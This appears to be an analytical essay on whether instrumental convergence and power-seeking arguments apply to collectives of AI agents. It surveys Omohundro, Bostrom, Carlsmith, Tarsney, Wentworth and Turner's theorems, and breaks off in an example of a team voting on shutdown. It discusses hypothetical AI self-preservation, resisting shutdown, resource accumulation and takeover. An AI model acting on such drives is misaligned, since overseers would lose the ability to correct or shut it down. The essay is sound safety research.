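# Do power-seeking and instrumental convergence arguments apply to AI collectives that are not unified agents?

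## The argument that AI systems will seek power, and what a non-unified collective is

An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals as a means to them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, serve almost any final goal, so many different agents will pursue them. Philosophers and AI researchers have used this claim to argue that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and that some may seek it at humanity's expense.

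The people who developed the argument mostly had a single agent in mind, one system with goals and plans for reaching them. Much of AI does not work like that. Companies chain together models that each do one small job, users give a project to a group of agents, and agents acting for different people deal with one another. A non-unified collective is a set of interacting AI systems, called its members, that has no single set of preferences and no central planner governing what the whole does. It is not obvious that the argument applies to such a collective, because it is unclear whose goals the extra power would serve.

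### The argument for a single agent

An early version comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. In the transcript of a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro counts as intelligent any system that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. The argument then goes roughly like this:

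1. A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software and hardware. An improvement pays off over the system's whole future, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change could damage the goal. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and to represent them as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.
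3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A self-improving system would try to remove such flaws, including ones that no competitor has exploited yet, and would end up choosing like the rational agent of economics textbooks.
4. By that agent's own standard, things go worse if somebody rewrites its utility function, switches it off, or leaves it short of space, time, matter and energy. So it will guard the function, protect itself and acquire resources.

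Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to resist unplugging even though nobody designed it to care about survival. Money for chess tutors or more computing time would also help it win, as would other people's machines. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves open the possibility that a designer could prevent them.

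The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His first thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so an intelligent agent won't necessarily have good aims. His second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so we can predict something about an agent even if we don't know its final goal. Bostrom lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that these aims help.

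Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most detailed version of the argument, in six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build a certain kind of AI system; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that only look good enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways; (5) together, this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, then raised it to over 10% in May 2022.

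The kind of system in question meets three conditions:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it has objectives, and it uses a model of how the world works to choose and carry out plans that serve them.
- Strategic awareness: its model is broad and accurate enough to show roughly what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the wider environment.

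AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game. Carlsmith's form of instrumental convergence applies only to systems that meet all three conditions. If such a system misbehaves because it is planning toward a bad objective, by default we should expect it to also seek power in unintended ways, because power amounts to having more options, and an agent with more options is more likely to find a good one.

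Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximizes a utility function, which steps 2 and 3 of Omohundro's argument were meant to establish. A collective may well fail at step 3 because, as Omohundro observed in the talk, irrationality in an agent made of many components often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. Carlsmith requires less, and explicitly allows that a planner may consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans.

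### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Bostrom's thesis runs two claims together: that certain aims are useful, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Two philosophers, Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pull them apart, and Thorstad adds another that the case for catastrophe needs. With power as the aim in question, they are:

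- Goal realization: power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to go after power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to go after it to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses a bank robbery to show the gap between goal realization and goal pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too. Goal realization concerns one goal at a time, whereas an agent has many goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. The gap between goal realization and catastrophic goal pursuit is even wider. Most people want a salary, but few would badly harm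 others to get rich, and hardly anyone is trying to rule the world.

Carlsmith discusses a related objection, that humans do not seem especially power-hungry, and replies that this reflects their circumstances. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is poorly rewarded, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This is a fair point about power that is easy to get, but it does not quite answer the bank case, since picking up the check robs nobody. The two examples differ in whether the agent has other values that weigh against taking power. Whether an AI system has such values depends on how people build and train it. Carlsmith also mentions an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying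 hidden or for spotting the hiders. Those agents had nothing like Thorstad's scruples, and Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning they did.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will be so badly misaligned that they would accept human disempowerment in pursuit of their goals. A system that is slightly too fond of people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but not a dangerous one. As evidence, Thorstad reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give tumors to every living human if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. However, a chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do over a long task with real resources at stake. Thorstad's stronger objection is that nobody has yet shown that AI systems would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways. This objection also applies to the formal power-seeking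 theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues.

Even goal realization is less sweeping than it sounds. Gallow points out that an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile, since gathering one would delay the milk. Gallow then uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random, and finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its desires, and toward choices that give it more options later, but not toward the other items on Bostrom's list. Desire preservation is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

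Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the argument. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function that has no built-in partiality toward any outcome, and finds that power, defined in several ways, is a convergent goal for an agent that maximizes expected utility. But we often cannot rank two options by power without knowing the agent's goals, and in those cases convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

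One member among many of similar ability is seldom in that position. Bostrom also noted in 2012 that an agent competing with others of comparable powers may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile, and that the strategic complications are not well understood. So the single-agent argument is most predictive in a situation that does not arise in a collective of rough equals.

### Four kinds of collective

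"AI collective" can refer to arrangements that have little in common, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. Most of these arrangements fall into four types.

The first example is a pipeline of narrow services. An insurer passes each claim through a chain of models: one reads the scanned form, another estimates the repair cost, another checks the policy, and the last drafts a letter. Each model is an AI service, a system that performs a bounded task on request, with limited resources and time, and then stops. The insurer has a purpose for the chain, but none of the models needs to represent that purpose.

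A team of agents is different because its members know the team's purpose. For example, when a user asks for a working online shop, several agents might write the database code, build the pages and test the result. They can still disagree about how to divide the work or when it is finished. If one coordinating agent decides everything the others do, the team has a central planner and is no longer non-unified.

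In a market, agents buy and sell things like space on cargo ships for different users. A good deal for one user is often a loss for another. The agents share rules, prices and a stock of goods, all of which lie outside them.

Finally, many copies of one model may work in separate conversations or on separate jobs, with no contact between them. Because they have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, they tend to respond similarly in similar situations.

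| Case | Goal | Memory | Weights | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of narrow services | None in common; the purpose is the operator's | Only what one stage passes to the next | Usually different | One, set by the operator |
| Team with one user's task | The same task, with separate sub-tasks | Common files and messages, separate working context | Often the same | One, set by the user |
| Market serving different users | Separate | Separate, apart from public prices and records | Same or different | Separate |
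| Copies working separately | Same trained tendencies, separate tasks | Separate | The same | Usually separate |

Copies are the easiest of these to misjudge, because their identical weights suggest that they share a goal. Omohundro's later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), argues that a system has reason to copy itself because losing any one copy then matters less. It adds that the copies will usually still try to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the shared utility function than of the others'. Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that software agents that can duplicate themselves and swap memories may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. A population of them might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons, and survival might largely mean that the goal continues. Both describe copies that share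 one final goal. Copies that take instructions from different users may share only habits, and two that bid for the same cargo space are rivals.

### What "the collective seeks power" can mean

Someone who worries that a collective will seek power may have any of three things in mind.

The simplest reading is that each member seeks power. The classic argument then applies directly to each member, and we need to check whether each one meets Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith's premises allow for this, since they require only that the power-seeking disempower humanity "in aggregate". But individual power-seeking doesn't necessarily give the group more power. If every agent in the cargo market hoards space, each leaves less for the others, and together they may hold no more than before. Their combined power-seeking threatens anyone outside the market only if the agents gain at outsiders' expense.

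Saying that a collective seeks power can also mean that the whole behaves like a power-seeking agent, whatever its members are doing. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that automates a chief executive's strategic planning with several systems. One predicts a plan's effect on long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks. No single system has to be trying to raise earnings within the law, but together they plan toward that goal, and they do so with strategic awareness if their models of the world are good enough. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behavior well. Passing this test would not by itself show that the combined system seeks power, only that the classic argument can be applied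 to it. Because designers assembled these systems to plan, the example also does not show that a loose set of systems will start planning unprompted, though Carlsmith thinks that is possible too.

The remaining possibility is that resources accumulate without anything seeking them. For example, a data center's scheduling software might give more computing time to whichever pipelines finished the most jobs last week. Pipelines with more time finish more jobs, so a few of them come to hold most of the machines. No member of the collective represents computing time as worth having, and the collective as a whole has no plan to get it. The allocation rule explains the accumulation, and instrumental convergence plays no part. An argument that such accumulation is likely therefore has to be about rules and incentives of this kind.

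Carlsmith regards harm without power-seeking as much less dangerous because nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. That comparison may understate the danger in the data center, where the process keeps running as long as the rule stays in place. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, since they are optimized to replicate, although they too lack the relevant agency.

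An engineer cannot determine which of these has happened from the total alone. If a group of agents has doubled its share of a company's computing time, the engineer would have to find out whether individual agents planned the increase, whether the group finds another way to increase its share when one is blocked, and whether the growth stops once somebody changes the scheduling rule.

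## What the argument requires of whoever is doing the acting

If an engineer finds that a group of agents planned its growing share of the machines, the next thing to establish is who did the planning. Instrumental convergence applies to a decision-maker with four properties:

- **A goal that persists.** Resources gathered today are useful only if they will still serve the goal when the time comes to spend them.
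- **Means-end reasoning.** The decision-maker has to work out that resources would help, and act on that.
- **A long horizon.** Gathering resources costs something now and pays off later.
- **Resources it can deploy.** It must be able to direct what it gathers toward its goal.

Whether acquiring resources helps an agent finish a task depends on its horizon. Suppose an agent can spend an hour getting a second machine, which would double its speed. A job that would have taken T hours now takes 1 + T/2 hours, which is an improvement only if T is more than two. A model that reads one insurance form in ten seconds would lose time by getting the machine, while an agent with a month of work ahead of it would finish in just over half the time if it got the machine first.

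Applied to each kind of collective as a whole, the four properties come out roughly like this:

| Case | Persisting goal | Means-end reasoning | Long horizon | Deployable resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of narrow services | Only the operator's | Little, and within single stages | No, each claim is a fresh job | Only the operator can redirect them |
| Team with one user's task | Until the task is done | Yes, if members plan together | As long as the project | Partly, since members share a budget but may disagree about it |
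| Market serving different users | None in common | In the traders, not the market | For some traders | No, each trader spends its own user's money |
| Copies working separately | Similar tendencies, different tasks | In each copy | Usually one conversation or job | No, each copy has only the access its user gave it |

A single cargo agent may have standing instructions, months to carry them out and money to spend, so the argument applies to it. The cargo market has these things only through its traders. The team as a whole comes closest to qualifying, but it lacks a way of settling disagreements that would make it choose as a single agent does, and it is not obvious that one exists.

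### Why capable agents might become coherent

An agent has coherent preferences if they are complete and free of cycles, so that its choices look like the maximization of one utility function. People usually expect capable agents to be coherent because of the money-pump argument, a version of which appeared in Omohundro's work. Suppose an agent has $100 and a contract with cloud provider A. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by enough to pay $1 for the switch. A broker who knows this offers it B, then C, then A. After three trades, the agent has its original contract and $97. After 33 rounds, it has $1. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to remove the cycle, and developers have a reason not to sell a product that behaves this way.

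Removing cycles is not enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer, meaning one that picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit that description if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
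- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

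Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that AI safety researchers have often cited to claim that any agent who breaks these axioms can be exploited. He found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does cover strategies that are worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

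Completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. A broker might offer you the album for your egg, then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar. You might accept both trades and end up a dollar short, but your preferences don't force you to. You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump used to argue for completeness. If the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy never requires it to choose against its preferences.

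In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. However, Thornley points out that the arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, not what AI systems will do.

Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. A single agent can keep that record, but a collective might not. If one member trades the egg for the album on Monday, and another member with no record of this pays a dollar to trade the album back for the egg on Tuesday, the collective has lost a dollar without any member making a mistake. A shared log would fix this if every member consulted it.

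Tarsney is also skeptical of the money-pump argument, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales as another critic. One problem is that a money pump does no harm until the agent meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the trades. Another is that checking a huge number of preferences against each other takes computation that might do more good elsewhere, such as in spotting fraud. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. So competition probably makes AI systems more coherent where incoherence would put them at a serious disadvantage, but there is no good reason to think that it makes them fully coherent.

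### Coherent members, incoherent group

The trouble with majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Say that three agents building an online shop have to choose among database designs A, B and C:

| Agent | Values at $20 | Values at $10 | Values at $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | A | B | C |
| Page agent | B | C | A |
| Testing agent | C | A | B |

Each agent's preferences are coherent, but the team's majority preferences form a cycle. The team prefers A to B by two votes to one, with the database and testing agents in favor. It prefers B to C with the votes of the database and page agents, and C to A with the votes of the page and testing agents.

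A contractor could now money-pump the team by charging $3 per switch, $1 from each agent. The team starts with A. The page and testing agents vote to switch to C, since each gains $10 for the $1 it pays. The database and page agents then vote to switch to B, and the database and testing agents vote to switch back to A. The team has now paid $9 to end up with its original design.

A rule against reopening old questions would stop this, but then the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the team votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A win, and starting with A against C makes B win. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three designs, so a group without a stable goal of its own may give a lot of power to one of its members.

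Switching to another voting rule does not solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied methods of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that a method work for any set of individual rankings, put X above Y whenever every member does, and rank X against Y using only how the members rank those two. Only dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one particular member's strict preferences, meet these requirements.

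A group can avoid the incoherence the theorem describes by measuring how strongly its members feel about each option, or by having members who see the options in similar enough ways. For example, if the three agents all ranked the designs by cost, no cycle would arise. Copies of one model are likely to agree more than models from different companies do, so a team of copies may well be more coherent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups organize themselves well enough to count as agents in their own right. But even a group whose members are each coherent has to arrange its own coherence.

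Markets, which use prices instead of votes, have a similar problem. For example, two agents might each have $12 to spend on storage and processing time. The archive agent buys six units of storage first and spends the rest on processing, while the analysis agent buys six units of processing first and spends the rest on storage.

- When processing costs $1 a unit and storage $2, the archive agent buys 6 units of storage, and the analysis agent buys 6 of processing and 3 of storage. Together they buy 6 of processing and 9 of storage.
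- When the prices swap, the archive agent buys 6 of storage and 3 of processing, and the analysis agent buys 6 of processing. Together they buy 9 of processing and 6 of storage.

In each situation, the pair spends $24 when it could have bought the other situation's basket for $21. A single buyer who wanted more of both goods would never do this, because it would mean preferring each basket to the other.

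In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that traders with well-behaved preferences can together produce almost any pattern of total demand, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The pattern must vary continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and balance the value of what traders want to buy against the value of what they want to sell. Some markets do act like one consumer, but we can't infer that a market will do so just because its traders are coherent.

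### Committees with vetoes

A group's preferences can also be incomplete without being cyclic. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if everyone agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can money-pump this committee, because its preferences contain no cycle, but its choices depend on where it started.

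Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of possibilities, can be represented by some committee of this kind. The main real-world example is financial markets, which are very hard to exploit and whose traders accept only deals they expect to benefit from. But a market's behavior also depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, who will never spontaneously vote to redistribute it. Two markets with the same prices today may respond differently tomorrow because different traders got rich in the past.

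This looks like good news for anyone worried about collectives, since here is a capable system that wastes nothing and still has no single goal for power to serve. Four years later, though, Wentworth took back part of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), because the members of a veto committee can often do better by giving up their vetoes. The essay's example has two members with these utilities:

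| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck. Suppose that over many evenings they get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. They then sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up a veto, with the chances set so that 10% of evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni. They now get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 1.8 to 1.9. Wentworth argues that members will keep signing such contracts until there is nothing left to gain, and that the committee then behaves like a single utility maximizer.

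The committee gains from merging only if it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. The original committee has no such trio and so no reason to merge, because it ranks plain pizza below both pepperoni and mushroom, and pizza with both toppings above them. Wentworth also notes that in other cases members may disagree about which offers are coming, they may fail to look ahead, or the bargaining may break down.

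The merging argument fits a collective better than a single agent. A single agent with a preferential gap need not contain separate parties who would profit from a contract, whereas the traders in a market exist and can negotiate. But people have been trading for a very long time, and economists mostly still deny that real markets act like one agent. Wentworth sees this as a business opportunity for whoever arranges the missing contracts. A simpler explanation is that such contracts are hard to negotiate and enforce. AI agents might make both much easier if they can negotiate quickly and verify one another's commitments. In that case a non-unified collective may become unified, and the single-agent argument would then apply to it. Agents working for different users would also need those users' permission to bind them to a contract, which gives people a chance to refuse.

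### How much rationality, and how much power

Tarsney gives the most careful account of what the argument requires of a decision-maker. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney treats the agent's goals as random and assumes only that any pattern of utilities is possible and that the agent is practically certain to care about something.

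A random agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, because the old best option is still available and a new one might be better. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to want them and will accept at least a small risk to get them. The same reasoning applies to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

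So Tarsney assumes very little about goals. The assumption about rationality is much stronger, because the agent has to maximize expected utility, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". In Tarsney's framework, more options can't hurt a utility maximizer, but they can hurt a group that votes. For example, the three agents choosing a database choose A if only A and B are available. If C is added and they vote on A against C first, C wins and then loses to B, so the team ends up with B even though a majority prefers A to B.

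Tarsney's proof that even a single agent's options can't always be ranked by power uses a choice like this one, with three possible outcomes:

- Option 1 lets the agent rule out any one outcome, after which the other two are equally likely.
- Option 2 lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each.

An agent that assigns utility 1 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third gets an expected utility of 1 from option 1 and 0.8 from option 2. An agent that assigns utility 1 to just one outcome and 0 to the others gets 0.5 from option 1 and 0.6 from option 2. So neither option ranks above the other, and most real decisions involve trade-offs like this.

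The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No utility maximizer would prefer any other situation, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and failure means 0, an agent that expects 0.2 by staying put should take a 30% chance of absolute power. An agent that expects 0.9 should take the gamble only if its chance of success is over 90%.

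A divided collective will rarely be able to gain near-absolute power, however much its members own between them. Suppose AI agents controlled every cargo ship on Earth. Acting together, they could stop world trade or send all the grain to one port. But if they work for rival users, no one can choose between those outcomes, so the collective does not have near-absolute power in Tarsney's sense. Humans might still lose control of shipping, which would be bad for them even if no one else gained it.

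That reach could appear in at least three ways. One agent could beat or buy out the others, the agents could merge in the way Wentworth describes, or they could be too agreeable. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Copies of a model that readily accept one another's proposals could be in a similar position, and a single bad suggestion might steer all of them. When agents want different things and won't defer, power is at least partly rivalrous, and each limits what the others can do.

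### Whether smarter systems are more coherent

This leaves open how coherent real AI systems are. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", and tested the idea with a small survey. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and organizations such as companies and governments. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which included how well each entity's behavior could be explained as the pursuit of one fixed goal. The raters did not know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

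This was a survey of opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment and noted that an intelligent creature might look incoherent only because we don't understand its plans. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that an organization's internal rules might let it direct many people toward a more coherent goal than they could manage alone. If so, a well-organized collective of AI models might be more coherent than its members, unlike the three voting agents, which are less coherent as a group than individually.

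In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of opinions. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into bias (making the same mistake every time) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1.

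Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but about the same or somewhat less consistent on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They ran these experiments in the summer of 2025, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

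*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that "incoherence" is a strange name for this measure. A model that is almost always right can score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed in reply that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure gives some evidence of whether separate runs of a model will go wrong in the same direction, which is what matters for a population of copies. It doesn't show whether a model has complete preferences or could carry out a long plan to gain power.

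Hägele and colleagues also averaged the answers of up to 32 runs of o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and bias did not change. The same arithmetic applies when the effects of many copies add up. Suppose that 10,000 copies each decide once how much computing time to request. Each request is off by a random amount, typically about 1 hour, and all the copies share a slight tendency to ask for 0.1 hours too much. For a single copy, about 99% of the squared error is variance, so it looks like a hot mess. Across all the copies, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 100 hours too much or too little, while the shared tendency adds up to 1,000 hours too much. This requires the random errors to be independent, so it would not work in a pipeline where each stage builds on the last one's mistakes. Where it does apply, a collective can drift steadily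 toward holding more resources even though no copy is pursuing them and each copy's errors look like noise.

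## What the power-seeking theorems say about group decisions

Two theorems give the power-seeking argument a mathematical form. The better-known one assumes an agent that always makes the best available choice, so it seems not to apply to a team whose votes form a cycle. The later one drops that assumption and covers many groups that vote. Whether such a group tends to keep itself running depends on its voting rule, especially on what happens when its members disagree.

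### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. They measure an agent's power by how well it could do from its current state, averaged over many reward functions it might have:

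POWER(s, γ; D) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as one now.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents what the agent might turn out to want.
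- V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it followed the best policy for R.
- E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts. Totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to get something like an average per step.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has only one state available, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, POWER is 9/10. A second state adds less if the agent can't stay in it. If the agent can stay in its first state but has to return there after every visit to the second, its POWER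 is only about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

These values depend on D. If D makes it certain that only the off state carries a reward, then off has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any D, so they count permutations of D. Permuting a reward function means assigning the same rewards to different states, so the reward for being off might go to a running state instead. They proved that if state s offers every option worth having at state t, after some states swap labels in pairs, then at least as many permutations of D give s more POWER than t as give t more POWER than s. This is because the same swap turns any D that favors t into one that favors s.

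They prove a similar result about actions. At a fork where one branch contains a copy of the other, and the agent has no other way into either, entering the larger branch is optimal for at least as many permutations as entering the smaller one. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximizes average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends not to get stuck in any one state if it could settle elsewhere. Researchers often model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

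"Most" in this theorem means only "at least as many as not", and it counts every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where most reward functions favor the action that leads to less POWER. This happens because POWER averages how much the agent stands to gain, while the count of permutations does not include the size of the gain.

### Agents that don't choose the best option

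*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the power-seeking proof does not require an optimal agent. A decision procedure takes some input, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if permuting its input can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

Their main example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

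| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A player who maximizes utility survives in four of the six cases.

For the general definition, let A be one set of outcomes (here, the ghost) and B another (the cherry and the apple). A procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation with the following property: whenever an input makes the procedure more likely to choose from A than from B, the permuted input makes it more likely to choose from B than from A. The proof is a matter of counting:

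1. Take any input that favors A. The permutation turns it into an input that favors B.
2. A permutation never turns two different inputs into the same one, so each input that favors A has its own partner that favors B.
3. There are therefore at least as many permuted inputs that favor B as favor A.
4. If n different permutations work, and no two of them ever produce the same input, each input that favors A has n partners, and at least n times as many inputs favor B.

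In Pac-Man, n is two, because we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. The tendency therefore gets stronger as more power is at stake, as Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis that includes both papers. If staying alive opened up 99 outcomes instead of two, at least 99% of the permutations would favor it.

The player doesn't have to be rational. A player who always picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six cases. One who picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favors the fruit in two cases and is evenly split in the other four. But the theorem doesn't apply to a player who goes to the ghost whatever the utilities are, because that player is not retargetable.

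It also does not apply to a system too weak to reach the larger set. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its rewards cannot make it go anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

### A team that votes on whether to stay on

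The games have one player each, but the input to a decision procedure doesn't have to be one agent's utility function. It can be a stack of ballots. To see what follows, consider an illustration that appears in neither paper. A team of three agents has to choose among off, which means shutting the team down, and a and b, which are two ways of staying in operation. The members rank the options like this:

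| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | a | b |
| 2 | off | b | a |
| 3 | a | b | off |

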